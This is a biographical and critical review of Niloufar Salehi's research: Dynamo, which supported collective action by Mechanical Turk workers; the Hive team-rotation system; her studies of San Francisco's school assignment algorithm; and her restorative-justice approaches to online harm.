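# Niloufar Salehi: from Stanford doctoral research to the UC Berkeley School of Information

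## Education and the Dynamo platform for Mechanical Turk workers (to 2015)

Niloufar Salehi is a computer scientist and associate professor at the UC Berkeley School of Information. She studies how people work and organise through computer systems, and how they can challenge a system that gets things wrong. Her field, human-computer interaction, covers the design of computer systems and the study of how people use them. Its researchers write software, but they also interview people and watch them at work, because a design's success depends on what people do with it.

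Salehi studied computer engineering at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran and co-authored a 2013 paper on Facebook use. She did her doctorate at Stanford University under Michael Bernstein, who had joined the faculty in January 2013 after writing an MIT thesis on software that relies on crowds of online workers. She finished in 2018, after building Hive, a system for online teams. Well before that, she worked on Dynamo, a website where Amazon Mechanical Turk workers could organise.

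### Mechanical Turk and its workers

Crowd work is paid work split into tasks and given out online to many people, usually strangers to one another. Amazon opened Mechanical Turk, its marketplace for such tasks, in late 2005, and the site once had more than 500,000 workers signed up, according to *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (Kauffman, 2026), an account by a worker who later became an organiser. Requesters, the people or organisations that post and pay for tasks, might want receipts typed up, audio transcribed or data sorted to train a machine-learning system. Academics also used the site heavily, mostly for surveys and experiments.

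Mechanical Turk workers, who often call themselves Turkers, had little say in the terms of their work. Irani (2025) describes the arrangement in *Turkopticon*. Amazon classed the workers as independent contractors, which in US law put them outside minimum-wage rules. Requesters could keep finished work and refuse to pay for it. A refusal also lowered the worker's approval rating, which was the percentage of submitted tasks that requesters had accepted. Amazon gave every worker such a rating, and a low one shut the worker out of other jobs.

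Mass rejections are harder on newcomers. If a requester rejects 100 tasks at once, a worker with 200,000 accepted tasks and no earlier rejections sees their approval rate drop from 100% to about 99.95% and will hardly notice. A worker with 400 accepted tasks drops to 80% and may have to take the worst-paid work on the site to recover.

Lilly Irani had already tried to shift this balance a little by founding Turkopticon with Six Silberman in 2009. Workers used this browser add-on and database to review requesters and warn one another about bad ones. By the time of Dynamo, Irani was a communication scholar at the University of California, San Diego, and became one of Salehi's main collaborators. The other co-authors were Bernstein, Ali Alkhatib, Eva Ogbe and two Mechanical Turk workers, Kristy Milland and one who signed the paper as Clickhappier, a screen name.

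### A year in the forums

The team had a stake in its subject, because its members had used Mechanical Turk both as requesters and as workers, and computer science had helped to make this kind of labour respectable. According to *We Are Dynamo* (2015), by Salehi, Irani and colleagues, the team spent more than a year reading worker forums, posting surveys on Mechanical Turk and talking with workers by email, private message and chat. They discussed the work and the project with over 100 people.

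Many of these workers were already acting together in small ways. They shared leads on good tasks and wrote scripts that improved Amazon's site. Members of one forum raised about $200 so that a family in trouble could give a little girl a Christmas. Each person could chip in five dollars without needing the others to agree, but pressing Amazon or requesters for better terms would affect everyone, including workers who wanted no part in it.

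Workers had reasons to avoid collective action. Some worried that Amazon or the requesters would blacklist agitators, and a suspended account meant lost income. Some thought that higher pay would drive requesters away. Most of those the team spoke with considered a union impractical because people arrived daily, might leave within the week, and worked for any one employer for minutes at a time. Many had come to the site for the independence it offered and doubted that a single voice could represent them. Workers also feuded on the forums, often over what it meant to be a good worker, and called the worst feuds "mega-drama".

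### How Dynamo worked

To join Dynamo, a worker completed a task the team posted on Mechanical Turk, open only to people with more than 100 approved tasks, and received a one-time registration code. Members could therefore trust that they were talking to fellow workers. The team kept no record linking Mechanical Turk accounts to Dynamo accounts, so an outsider could not easily trace a comment to a worker's Mechanical Turk account. Each member picked a randomly generated screen name made of an adjective and an animal, such as light_dragonfly, which let people from feuding forums talk without recognizing each other. The researchers had worried that this would also cut workers off from existing friends, but workers kept up with what their own forum was doing on Dynamo through conversations elsewhere.

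Dynamo members could propose ideas of up to 140 characters, which other members voted up or down. An idea became a campaign once it had 25 votes in favour and more votes for than against. Every idea had a discussion thread. Campaigns also had a wiki for joint drafting, buttons for signing a declaration, and email updates that the team wrote when there was news.

In the first six months, 470 workers registered and discussed 22 ideas. One was to exempt workers who had completed more than 10,000 tasks from Amazon's tests to check that they were human. Another was a rival marketplace that workers would run themselves. Two of the ideas became campaigns.

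### The guidelines and the letters

The first campaign was about academic researchers, which somewhat surprised the researchers behind Dynamo. Shortly before the platform opened, an academic had filled Turkopticon with invented requesters and reviews as an experiment, which a university ethics board (institutional review board) had approved. Workers spent at least 50 hours over two days trying to find out whether they were looking at a scam, vandalism or research, according to the *Guidelines for Academic Requesters* that they went on to write. Turkopticon hosts an October 2014 version of the guidelines.

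The workers asked academics to give their names and a contact at their ethics board, to estimate honestly how long a task takes, and to approve work within about seven days. They also asked them to reject work only as a last resort, and never to block people just to stop them taking a survey twice, since Amazon might permanently suspend a blocked worker. The drafters wrote that many workers regarded $0.10 a minute, or $6 an hour, as the ethical minimum. This was below the US federal minimum wage of $7.25, and they noted that workers' own ideas of fair pay ranged from $6 to $22 an hour.

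Anger prompted workers to start drafting, and several volunteered to lead, but weeks later the wiki was only half written and contributions had nearly stopped. One worker then spent twenty hours completing a first draft. After a week for comments, the group froze the text, and workers sought signatures in their own forums and later among researchers. When the paper appeared, 171 workers and 45 requesters had signed.

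The second campaign was a reaction to press stories that showed Turkers as downtrodden cogs in a machine. Its organisers asked workers to write to Jeff Bezos, then head of Amazon, and tell him who they were, so that he would see them as people who deserved "respect, fair treatment and open communication". The idea drew 50 votes and became a campaign in early October 2014. The organisers also raised $60 and posted a task on Mechanical Turk that paid workers to take a three-minute break and read about Dynamo.

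After weeks of discussion, six people had written letters. Some of the researchers knew journalists interested in crowd work and, with the group's permission, asked them for advice on publicity. They came back with concrete suggestions and set a deadline. Another burst of activity followed an article in *The Guardian*, and 21 workers eventually posted their letters publicly. *The Daily Beast* and two European radio stations also covered the campaign.

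### Stalling, friction and the work of organising

Both campaigns came close to failing, and Salehi and colleagues call the two main dangers stalling and friction. An effort stalls when it loses momentum. The next step is unclear or too much for one person, and members see that nobody is posting and become less willing to put in time. Friction is active criticism with no suggestion of how to proceed, and it often came from newcomers. One worker complained that the guidelines contained advice on asking workers to download software, which Amazon's rules forbade, and then attacked the document in general. Some critics threatened to withdraw their endorsement and to tell their forums to do the same.

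Solving one of these problems could cause the other. People who feared an argument stopped posting. When someone made a decision just to get things moving, it gave everyone else something to object to. When the team tried to end one stuck debate by cutting the disputed section, its author protested, which started a new dispute.

The researchers found no remedy they could build into the software. Work by people the members trusted did help, and much of it was dull and draining. In the quarrel over software downloads, the team asked the two workers involved whether a deadline would help. Members could argue about the date, but having one pushed them towards concrete proposals.

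At other times the researchers acted first and invited people to reverse what they had done. With the guidelines nearly due and the section on violations still blank, they drafted three email templates for workers: one to tell a requester about the guidelines, one to warn of next steps, and one to inform the ethics board. Some workers were angry and felt that the templates limited them. The researchers gave way on the disputed parts, and drafting resumed. The invitation to undo a change had to be explicit, because when a researcher once edited the wiki without offering it, a worker who disliked the edit left it alone for fear of giving offence.

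Members also needed to believe that their efforts could succeed. The team arranged for a major academic blog to publish the guidelines, which gave the drafters a reason to finish. In the letter campaign, an organiser told a doubter that two people had already received personal replies. When an argument broke out, the researchers restated the critic's complaint as fairly as they could, then made a proposal that people could answer with yes or no. Workers who rejected the proposal often offered a better one. Schaffhauser (2015), in *Researchers Help Online Workers Act on Grievances*, quotes Salehi calling all this "the labor of action".

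The paper won an honourable mention for best paper at CHI 2015, the leading HCI conference; Bernstein lists five such mentions for that year's conference. Its account of organising is its most original part, but it is difficult to test because there were only two campaigns and no comparison group, and the people who did the organising also judged whether it had helped. They had advantages that most organisers lack, such as friendly journalists and access to an academic blog, so workers without a university's support might get much less out of the same techniques. Salehi and her co-authors acknowledge that this kind of labour depends on knowing the people involved and that some of it cannot scale.

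### Effects on pay and conduct

The signatures are weak evidence that any of this changed how requesters behaved. Du and Lease (2022), in *Voices of Workers*, cite estimates of more than 100,000 active workers on the site, so fewer than one in 500 had signed. The requesters' signatures matter more because requesters set the pay, but signing was voluntary, and those who signed probably already treated workers decently. The number of academic signatories later passed 60, which is still tiny for a site that so many researchers used.

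Salehi and colleagues did not measure pay, rejections or approval times before and after the guidelines, but they do report anecdotes. One worker saw Dynamo's recommendations on the closing page of an academic survey, and an organiser of the letter campaign reported getting "action on what I asked for" after writing in. The researchers count the letters as a success because workers wanted positive publicity and got it. But the organisers had also asked for fair treatment and open communication, and newspaper articles are not evidence that they got either. The project does show that a few hundred wary strangers could agree on a text and present it to the people who paid them, which had been far from obvious.

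Later events give little reason to think that pay improved. Kauffman recalls that "a handful of institutions" took up fair-pay guidelines while the work was typically underpaid. Irani describes a later campaign against mass rejections, in which a requester refuses to pay for a large batch of work. A 2021 petition drew a few thousand signatures, many times Dynamo's total. Amazon corresponded and met with the organisers over three years but took no concrete action. In 2022 AI Insights rejected all 70,000 of its penny tasks. Amazon's representatives admitted that the rejections were unfair, but Amazon still refused to compensate the workers. Dynamo's guidelines were for academics, so this was hardly their failure, but under a voluntary code requesters could still withhold payment and Amazon did not have to intervene.

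The guidelines are now with Turkopticon, which Irani and a committee of workers turned into a worker-led organisation from 2019. The text carries a note that Turkopticon is updating it, but it is still the 2014 version, with the 2014 pay figures. Amazon permanently closed Mechanical Turk on September 30, 2026 (*Closure FAQs*, 2026), so institutions can no longer apply the rules to new tasks on the site workers wrote them for. A university could still use most of them for another platform. Nobody seems to have counted how many institutions made them binding on their researchers, but Kauffman's "handful" suggests few did.

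It is also unclear whom Dynamo's members spoke for. Du and Lease analysed 26 threads from about six years of a Reddit forum for Turkers, in which journalists or researchers asked for interviews or members discussed news coverage. The replies were mostly unfriendly. Workers asked what the interview paid, said that reporters had misquoted them, and resented comparisons with slavery. Several feared any publicity, because bad press might scare requesters away and good press would bring in more workers to compete for the same tasks. Their circumstances also varied widely. One wrote, "I turk to survive," while another was earning money for bubble tea and Christmas presents.

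A letter campaign to newspapers exposes all of these people, whether or not they want it. One worker had raised this concern on Dynamo, warning the others to think about "how loudly we start to shout" in case lawmakers took an interest. The team invited the worker to help edit the campaign's goals and to write a letter explaining the concern. That was a decent way to treat one dissenter, but it did nothing for the many thousands who had never joined.

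Du and Lease's evidence has its own biases. They chose threads about the press in a single forum, and they acknowledge missing workers who do not post there. Lease was also an Amazon Scholar, which the paper discloses. The workers in these threads most disliked outsiders telling sad stories about them, and the letters tried to replace such stories with first-hand accounts. The finding is therefore weaker evidence against the campaigns themselves than against treating Dynamo as the voice of Turkers in general. Salehi and colleagues had only set out to form groups "just large enough to take action".

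Turkopticon's organisers later dealt with the problem by surveying workers in 2020 before choosing a cause. They chose mass rejections because the overwhelming majority of respondents thought them unfair. They postponed the question of a minimum wage, which Dynamo's members had put at ten cents a minute, because it still divided workers.

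## Online teams, the Hive system and the Stanford doctorate (2016 to 2018)

Dynamo's members had to write their guidelines with whoever happened to turn up. In her next projects at Stanford, Salehi worked on a more general form of that problem: how people who meet online can learn from one another, work as a team and design something together. Her focus moved from supporting workers' campaigns to designing the groups themselves. She and her co-authors still cited Dynamo's guidelines when they set the pay for their Mechanical Turk experiments.

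### Atelier and Huddler

Atelier was a system for freelancers on Upwork, a marketplace for skilled online work such as programming and design. Ryo Suzuki of the University of Colorado Boulder was the paper's first author, and Salehi, Michelle Lam, Juan Marroquin and Bernstein worked on the system at Stanford. In the team's survey of 96 freelancers, 94% wanted to broaden their skills, but many could not afford unpaid hours of study. Atelier therefore turned paid jobs into short internships. A beginner did the job while an expert broke it into steps, held office hours and checked the result. By default the two split the fee equally.

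For *Atelier*, Suzuki, Salehi and colleagues (2016) hired 22 beginners to build the same online shop for $300, some with a mentor and some alone. Fourteen produced work the team could use. An outside expert who did not know which beginners had mentors gave the mentored sites a median score of 6.0 out of 10 and the others 5.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The chat logs are more encouraging. One mentor took a few minutes to trace a fault to a missing question mark after a beginner had spent hours on it. But mentored beginners needed about 41 hours on average, so splitting the fee evenly with their mentors paid them less than $4 an hour, while the mentors made about $28 an hour.

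Salehi built Huddler with Andrew McCabe, Melissa Valentine and Bernstein to keep teams of crowd workers together. Crowd workers log on when it suits them, so a team on Mechanical Turk usually consisted of whoever was around. In *Huddler*, Salehi, McCabe and colleagues (2016) tested whether this mattered by having teams of three or four write five short advertisements for Kickstarter products. Some workers kept the same teammates and others got new ones every round. The researchers then ran the advertisements on Google and found no significant difference through the third round. By the fifth, people clicked on the stable teams' advertisements about twice as often (0.3% of showings against 0.14%).

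When a teammate was missing, Huddler looked for a replacement. It scored each candidate's familiarity with the team by counting the tasks they had done together, weighted by how the workers had rated one another. It then multiplied this score by the estimated chance that the candidate would answer in time. In a trial with 211 workers over seven weekdays, Huddler formed teams in about 18 minutes on average, compared with 80 minutes for a version that ignored both familiarity and individual response times.

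The system also repeatedly invited people who answered quickly. In the versions that estimated each worker's availability, the busiest tenth of workers did 69% of the tasks, and many others never got an invitation. Salehi and colleagues also noted in their closing discussion that earlier research on organisations had found that newcomers make teams more creative, up to a point. A system that always selects familiar teammates loses that benefit, and Hive was an attempt to get some of the benefits of both familiar and new teammates.

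### How Hive works

Large online design contests collect thousands of ideas, but participants rarely build on one another's. Research suggests that people are much more likely to take up an unfamiliar idea when they work closely with someone who holds it than when they see it on a list. *Hive* (Salehi and Bernstein, 2018) drew on this research to present a system that moves people between teams.

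An organiser divides a project into phases and sets a team size, normally three to five. Every team gets a channel in the chat program Slack, a shared folder and a team lead. Leads never change teams, so somebody always remembers what the team has decided. Between phases, Hive uses a method called network rotation to choose which other members to move, and asks their new teammates to welcome them.

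Hive starts from a graph, a network in which each person is a point and the line between two people has a number, or edge weight, for their familiarity, from 0 for strangers to 1 for a very strong tie. When two people share a team, the number rises along a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that levels off, so people who already know each other well gain little familiarity from another day together. With the steepness Salehi and Bernstein chose (k = 8), one day takes two strangers from 0 to 0.16. Hive also multiplies all existing weights by 0.8 at every step, so ties fade when people stop working together.

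Hive then scores each possible arrangement G:

f(G) = α × TieStrength(G) + (1 − α) × Efficiency(G)

TieStrength is the average weight between people on the same team, multiplied by a constant (0.005 in these studies) to make it comparable with Efficiency, which measures how easily views can spread across the network. Salehi and Bernstein describe Efficiency as the average path length between two people. This is confusing because long paths make it harder for views to spread, yet the formula favors high values. They presumably meant the measure they cite by Vito Latora and Massimo Marchiori, which averages the inverse of each distance. The parameter α sets the balance between TieStrength and Efficiency. When α is 1 the teams never change, and when it is 0 familiarity has no effect. Hive normally uses 0.5.

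In an invented example, A, B and C have worked together for one day, and so have D, E and F. Every tie within a team has a strength of 0.16, and nobody knows anyone on the other team. C and F then swap places. Each new team has one familiar pair and two pairs of strangers, so average familiarity within teams falls from 0.16 to about 0.05, or slightly less once the old ties fade. But C knows A and B and now works with D and E. Once the new teams have worked together, a view can pass between any two people in at most two steps. If each tie counts as one step and an unreachable pair scores 0, the inverse-distance measure rises from 0.40 to 0.83.

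With dozens of people, there are too many combinations of moves to check them all. Hive also can't evaluate each move separately, because there is no point in moving someone to a team to meet a person who is about to leave it. Instead, Hive uses a stochastic (random) search. It starts with no moves, picks a permitted one at random, keeps it if f(G) increases, and tries another. Nobody can move twice in a round, and teams must stay within the size limits. Each step has a two-in-a-million chance of ending the run. Hive does a thousand runs and uses the best result, which may not be the best possible.

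### Testing network rotation

Salehi and Bernstein recruited 115 Mechanical Turk workers for three days and asked them to design a neighbourhood space, about the size of a school playground, that would bring people together. The work took around six hours and paid $99.40 on average. Some workers stayed in static teams, some changed teams through network rotation, and some changed teams under a version of Hive that optimised only for efficiency. Uncapped, that version would have made about 52 moves. Pilots had shown that so much movement was very disruptive, so the researchers capped it at 27, roughly the number made in network rotation.

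Each of the 29 teams submitted three proposals. One independent reviewer with design experience compared them in pairs without knowing which condition each team was in, and software turned the comparisons into scores.

| Condition | Teams | Mean score (standard deviation) | Proposals in the top third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static teams | 9 | 46 (17) | 6 |
| Efficiency only | 10 | 47 (23) | 9 |
| Network rotation | 10 | 60 (20) | 17 |

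The researchers ran a regression on transformed scores, controlling for the initial creativity of each team's members. Teams with network rotation scored significantly higher than static teams (coefficient 8.34, standard error 3.86, p < 0.05), but teams with rotation for efficiency alone did not (0.72, standard error 3.91). The difference between the two rotating groups was borderline significant (p = 0.05).

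The chat logs fit the idea that newcomers shift a team's thinking. The vocabulary of network-rotation teams changed more than that of static teams between the first and second phases, but not between later phases. However, people who had just changed teams felt less safe speaking up and taking risks, especially late in the project, though their scores recovered a round later.

This is promising evidence for mixing people, but it is weaker than it looks in the table. Only one judge rated the proposals, and the regression counted all 87 as independent observations even though each team wrote three. If a team's proposals resembled one another, the true uncertainty was larger than reported, and the main result was already close to the threshold for statistical significance.

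The evidence for the algorithm itself is even weaker, because the experiment had no group that changed teams at random. In Salehi and Bernstein's simulations, network rotation needed more than about 50 people and more than four phases before its effect on the network differed meaningfully from that of random rotation. The experiment's network-rotation group had about 40 people and four phases. The difference between the two rotating groups does suggest that it matters who moves, but that comparison is the borderline one.

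### The Firefox accessibility drive

Mozilla used Hive from August 28 to September 1, 2017, to look for ways to make its Firefox browser more accessible. Mozilla (2017) asked volunteers for about an hour a day and gave each day its own phase: inspire, define, ideate, prototype and test. Of the 113 people who joined, 98 finished, in 23 teams. About 42% of them had direct experience of disability and accessibility needs. The team leads, who were disabled or cared for someone who was, received a $150 gift card, and everyone else worked unpaid.

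The teams produced about 60 proposals. One was for a button that grows when a user tries to click it and misses. Another would let deaf people use a friend's sign-language name when writing an email. An accessibility panel at Mozilla reviewed the proposals, and Mozilla picked five to pursue. Most of the 35 volunteers who answered the final survey liked changing teams. Seventeen mentioned new perspectives and eight enjoyed working with more people, while three disliked the changes and three had mixed feelings. Nearly two-thirds of those who finished did not respond, so the survey may well have missed some who were less happy.

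A front-end developer who took part enjoyed the week but found it rushed. In hidde.blog's *Accessibility Design Drive*, the developer describes doing the work after hours, changing teams by the third day, and turning to friends and Twitter when solutions were hard to think of. On the last day the team ran out of time and did not test its ideas with users. Salehi and Bernstein write that participants found a user and gathered feedback in that phase, so their description does not fit every team.

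Participants mostly asked for more control over the rotations, such as earlier notice or a way to stop a disruptive one. Salehi and Bernstein suggested giving each team a single veto. They also acknowledged that Mozilla had made many of the decisions about the process, including who could take part and how to share the results. In their ethical discussion, they warned that someone could use rapid team changes to break ties among workers and stifle collective action. An employer could do this by running the same software with α at zero.

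Probably none of the five chosen proposals reached users. Salehi and Bernstein write in their introduction that Mozilla planned to prototype and deploy them, but their later summary of Mozilla's blog mentions only further testing and development. There seems to be no public record of Firefox adopting one. Mozilla's *Web Accessibility* (2019), a post about its accessibility work some 20 months after the drive, announces a toolbar that works entirely by keyboard and credits two blind engineers for much of Firefox's screen reader support, but does not mention the drive. A general blog post could easily leave out a project that was still going, so the omission is only weak evidence that Mozilla dropped the ideas.

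### The doctorate and the move to Berkeley

While Hive was under way, Salehi was selected for the 2017 Rising Stars workshop, which prepares women for academic careers in electrical engineering and computer science. Her abstract and short biography for the workshop, *Hive* (2017), list a Stanford Graduate Fellowship and a Stanford School of Engineering Fellowship. The graduate fellowship helped fund Huddler and Hive.

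She completed her thesis, *Design for Collective Action*, in 2018 and joined the UC Berkeley School of Information the same year. The Hive paper, published that November, lists her address as South Hall, the school's building in Berkeley.

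## Berkeley: school assignment and online harm (from 2018)

At Berkeley, Salehi began to study systems that other people had built and that the public could not easily avoid, such as the software that assigns children to public schools and the way social media companies deal with abuse. As with Dynamo, she started with the people affected. In both cases, she came to think that the institutions in charge were collecting the wrong information from them.

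### How San Francisco assigned places

Most US school districts assign children by address, so segregated neighbourhoods produce segregated schools. San Francisco had tried various forms of school choice for almost forty years when, in 2011, it adopted a matching algorithm, which assigns students to schools using ranked preferences and priority rules. Salehi studied the algorithm with Samantha Robertson and Tonya Nguyen, both of Berkeley. *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* (2021), their paper, describes how it worked and why the district gave up on it.

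Families could rank as many of the city's 72 elementary school programmes as they liked. The district gave priority at each school first to siblings of current pupils, then to children from the neighbourhoods whose schools had the lowest test scores. Children who lived in a school's attendance area also had some priority, and a lottery broke ties.

The district used a variant of Top Trading Cycles. In the textbook version of this procedure, every child points to their favourite school that still has room, and every school points to the remaining child with the highest priority there. These links always form at least one loop. Every child in a loop gets the school they are pointing to, and the procedure repeats with the remaining children. Suppose Ana has top priority at Oak Street but prefers Hill Street, while Ben has top priority at Hill Street but prefers Oak Street. Ana points to Hill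 Street, which points to Ben, who points to Oak Street, which points back to Ana, so Ana gets Hill Street and Ben gets Oak Street.

Economists call this procedure strategy-proof because families can safely rank schools in their true order of preference. Once a school points to a child, it keeps doing so until that child has a place, so a child who misses out on a popular first choice still has the same priority to trade.

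In December 2018 the San Francisco Board of Education voted to stop using the system and design a new one. The district's first stated goal had been to "reverse the trend of racial isolation", but the board found that segregation had increased since the algorithm was introduced. Many schools were more segregated than the neighbourhoods around them, and many parents were unhappy with the process.

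### Where the assumptions failed

Robertson and colleagues interviewed 13 parents by phone in 2020, recruiting them through online parenting groups. They read the district's assignment policy, the board's 2018 resolution, a presentation by the African American Parent Advisory Council, and 128 Reddit posts by people who had used the system. They also analysed the 2017 kindergarten applications of 4,594 children, which a local journalist had obtained through a public records request. Then they compared what economists and the district had assumed about families with what families did.

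The designers had expected people to accept their result as fair once someone explained the logic. None of the 13 parents felt they clearly understood the algorithm. Many thought it was mostly a lottery, and one said it "could be bingo in the background for all I know". Some parents had told another to list as many schools as possible, while others had said to list only two for a better chance at those. In fact, a shorter list cannot improve a child's chances at the schools on it. A third parent took a disappointing first result calmly and entered the next round. When that round produced the same school, the parent began to wonder whether it made sense to play by the rules.

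Robertson and colleagues also suspected that better-off families were gaming the system. Children given priority for living in underserved neighbourhoods listed 5.5 schools on average, other applicants 11.6, and white applicants 16.5. This is weak evidence of gaming, because an honest family that could well miss its first choice might also list every school it would accept. Children with the priority had little need for a long list, since 96% of them got their first choice, against 58% of other applicants. The researchers acknowledge that this could explain the shorter lists.

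Another assumption was that the right to apply to any school gave every family the same opportunities. A district counsellor told one parent of a child with special needs about a school three blocks uphill, but the family had no car and the parent could not imagine getting the child there in the rain. Across the city, children with the priority enrolled in schools where 45.0% of third graders met the state's English standard, compared with 57.2% at the schools other children enrolled in. The advisory council also pointed out that Black pupils still faced racism in racially mixed classrooms, so a school with high scores was not necessarily better for them.

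Choice was also supposed to improve the schools by making unpopular ones compete for applicants. This works only if popularity follows quality and unpopular schools have the money to respond. Parents relied heavily on other parents' opinions and on test scores, which largely reflect the wealth and race of a school's pupils. Some Reddit users said that advantaged parents dismissed good schools because of thinly veiled racist and classist stereotypes. The district complained of "unhealthy competition" that had left some schools with 100 pupils and others with nearly 700.

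Finally, the priority for local children only helped if their school had room, and some attendance areas contained more children than their school could take. One Reddit user learned that the local school might not have a place for their child, and feared that the family's circumstances would make it impossible to travel to another. But in 2013–14, 54% of kindergarten applicants did not list their attendance-area school, so returning to neighbourhood assignment would also have taken choice away from many families.

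The study is better evidence of how parents experienced the system than of why segregation grew. The twelve interviewees who gave background information all came from households with a bachelor's degree, and none was Black. Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that they heard too little from low-income, Black and Hispanic families, whom the district most wanted to help. They also could not compare San Francisco with what it would have looked like without the algorithm.

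### When a family likes none of the schools

A year earlier, Robertson and Salehi had used the same case to make a broader argument in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020). Some machine-learning researchers had proposed giving people a say in algorithms by collecting and combining their preferences. Robertson and Salehi doubted that this would give people enough of a say, because someone else chooses the options.

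A ranking shows which available schools a family prefers, but not whether any of them is good enough. Suppose two families submit the same list, with Oak Street first and Hill Street second. One would be happy with either school. The other thinks both are unsafe for their child and has put the less bad one first. If both children get Oak Street, the district counts both families as satisfied.

The advisory council wanted the district to create good programmes in poorer neighbourhoods so that children would not have to leave their communities, a demand that parents could not express by ranking the existing schools. Robertson and Salehi draw on the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between voice (speaking up to change an organisation) and exit (leaving it). A ranked list gives parents a little voice, since they can tell the district which schools they prefer but not why. Only families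 with enough money can exit to a private school.

They also object to treating families' combined preferences as what is best for the city. Those preferences were segregated by race and income, so schools would have stayed segregated even if every child had got their first choice.

Robertson and Salehi suggest that families could weight features such as distance and language programmes, help decide the order of the priorities, and discuss the trade-offs in public. As an example of technical work informing such a debate, they describe how Matt Kasman, then a doctoral student at Stanford, showed district officials simulations in 2014 of a proposal to put local children ahead of those from underserved neighbourhoods. The simulations suggested that this would make access less equal, and the officials rejected it.

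Robertson and Salehi argue that many families have no time for board meetings after researching schools, and that the ranked list is often their only contact with the enrolment system. This is a reasonable answer to a district that might say the ranking is only for filling next year's places and parents can complain about the schools at a board meeting. Weighted features would not solve the problem entirely, though, because someone still has to decide which features go on the form.

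Robertson, Salehi and colleagues took this up in *Expressiveness, Cost, and Collectivism* (2023), which added interviews from Oakland. It was Salehi's first work with Catherine Albiston of Berkeley and Afshin Nikzad of the University of Southern California, who later co-founded a company with her. The paper drew on 27 interviews and deliberately included the poorer families and those with limited English whom the San Francisco study had missed. The researchers concede that no format can capture every need. They judge a format by what people can express in it, how much effort it takes, and whether the combined answers can serve a shared goal.

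One Oakland parent used to walk to school with her son, then started learning to drive because the bus took so long. A district that sees only how she ranked schools might assume she has not heard of the better-funded ones farther away and send her a brochure, when she needs transport.

### The defence, and the redesign

The best case for matching algorithms starts with the problems of the alternatives. *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025), a survey of the research, traces school choice to concerns about assigning children by where they live. Under that system, a family with enough money can get a place at a good school by buying a house nearby. Some other choice systems penalise families for ranking schools honestly. In one common design, schools first admit the children who ranked them first, so a child who ranks a popular school first and doesn't get in may find that the second choice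 is already full. San Francisco's procedure didn't expose families to that risk.

The priority for underserved neighbourhoods also helped some children attend schools with better test results. About three-quarters of the children who received it enrolled outside those neighbourhoods. At the schools they attended, 45.0% of third graders met the English standard, compared with 31.6% at their average neighbourhood school. On this view, the algorithm worked as intended, and the segregation came from families' preferences and the district's priority rules. The district could keep the algorithm and change the priorities or add quotas.

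Robertson and colleagues accept that priorities and quotas can help, but they reply that putting individual preferences first is a political choice and offers little to families without the time or money to choose well. This seems largely right, but it is a stronger objection to citywide choice than to matching as a method.

Under San Francisco's replacement plan, families would still choose schools, but only within a geographical zone determined by their address. The district would draw each zone to reflect the city's mix of incomes, races and levels of English. In April 2023, more than four years after the vote, Robertson and colleagues still described this as a proposed system, so their account does not show whether families now apply by zone. Kaleigh Mentzer, who worked on the city's assignment algorithms for a Stanford doctorate, says that the research influenced district policy. Salehi's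 studies came after the vote, so they could not have caused it.

The National Science Foundation and the William T. Grant Foundation, which funds research on young people, supported her work on schools. The National Science Foundation's repository lists its award 2131519 under *Expressiveness, Cost, and Collectivism*. The William T. Grant Foundation made her one of its Scholars, and its page on Salehi links her to the class it announced in April 2022. The programme pays for five years of research and mentoring. Awards were $350,000 until 2025, according to the foundation's *Five Early-Career Researchers Selected for the William T. Grant Scholars Class*. In her project, she examines how community participation could help to build assignment software that reduces inequality. A further grant in 2023 supported her mentoring of the doctoral student Angela Jin. The foundation's *Mentoring and Career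 Development* (2023) describes Jin's plan for an experiment on how the format of a preference form affects what parents can express.

### Moderation and the people it leaves out

Salehi's objection to content moderation is also about the questions an institution asks. A moderator who receives a report decides whether the post breaks a rule, then removes, demotes or flags it, or leaves it alone. The platform may also ban the post's author. Nobody has to find out what the target of the abuse needs, which could be advice, an apology or reassurance that they were not to blame, and the offender has no opportunity to make amends.

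Her alternative comes from restorative justice, which addresses harm by establishing who was hurt, what they need and who is obliged to meet those needs. Schools and some criminal justice systems already use it. A trained facilitator first meets the person harmed for a "pre-conference" to talk through what happened and what would help. Those involved may then meet in a "circle" to agree on a plan, sometimes with the offender, relatives and other members of the community.

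The National Science Foundation supported this research under award 1948067. The project's abstract, available on the grants database Grantome, proposes a study of what online communities need and a prototype for moderating Twitter on restorative principles. GamesBeat's *UC Berkeley’s Niloufar Salehi on restorative justice in social media* reported the grant in August 2020.

*Addressing Interpersonal Harm in Online Gaming Communities* (2023), which came out of that award, draws on interviews with 23 people from communities around the game Overwatch, including moderators, victims and offenders. The researchers found a need for restorative justice, but also cultural, technical and resource-related obstacles to adding it to a system built around punishment. The foundation's repository lists a related study in which harmed adolescents identified five needs: making sense of what had happened,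 emotional support, safety, wider change and retribution, which is hard to reconcile with a move away from punishment.

Salehi also studied how American Muslims respond to hostile stories about themselves online, with the political scientist Nazita Lajevardi, Roya Pakzad of the technology and human rights group Taraaz, and Mariam Asad. In their 2023 paper, listed on the project's website, Our Muslim Voices, they argue that sustained harm limits how far such efforts can reach people outside the group. Facebook partly funded the project. Meta Research's *Announcing the winners of phase two content policy research awards* (2019) lists Salehi as one of 11 winners, for a proposal called "Countering Harmful Speech Online". The team says that Facebook had no editorial input and no access to its data.

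### SnuggleSense

Sijia Xiao, one of Salehi's doctoral students, built a software version of the pre-conference. Salehi and the Berkeley professor Coye Cheshire co-chaired her dissertation, *Empowering Online Harm Survivors to Addressing Harm with a Restorative Justice Approach* (Xiao, 2024). *SnuggleSense* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) presents a website that helps people who have suffered online abuse work out what they need and whom to ask for it, especially when no facilitator or friend is available.

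The user describes the incident, their feelings, its effects and what they need. They then write a plan on digital sticky notes, each with one person or group and one action, such as a friend offering reassurance or a moderator issuing a warning. SnuggleSense shows them notes from other survivors, which they can add to their own plan. Finally, they arrange the notes on a timeline and decide whether to share the plan with future users.

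To find similar survivors, the software compares answers to multiple-choice questions about the type of harm, where it happened, how many people were responsible and how the user knew them. Each option that two people both ticked or both left blank adds 1/n to their similarity score, where n is the number of options in the question. The suggestions come from the three people with the highest scores. This measure is crude because shared blanks count as much as shared experiences. On a question with six options, someone who ticked only name-calling and someone who ticked only sexual harassment would match on the other four and score 0.67.

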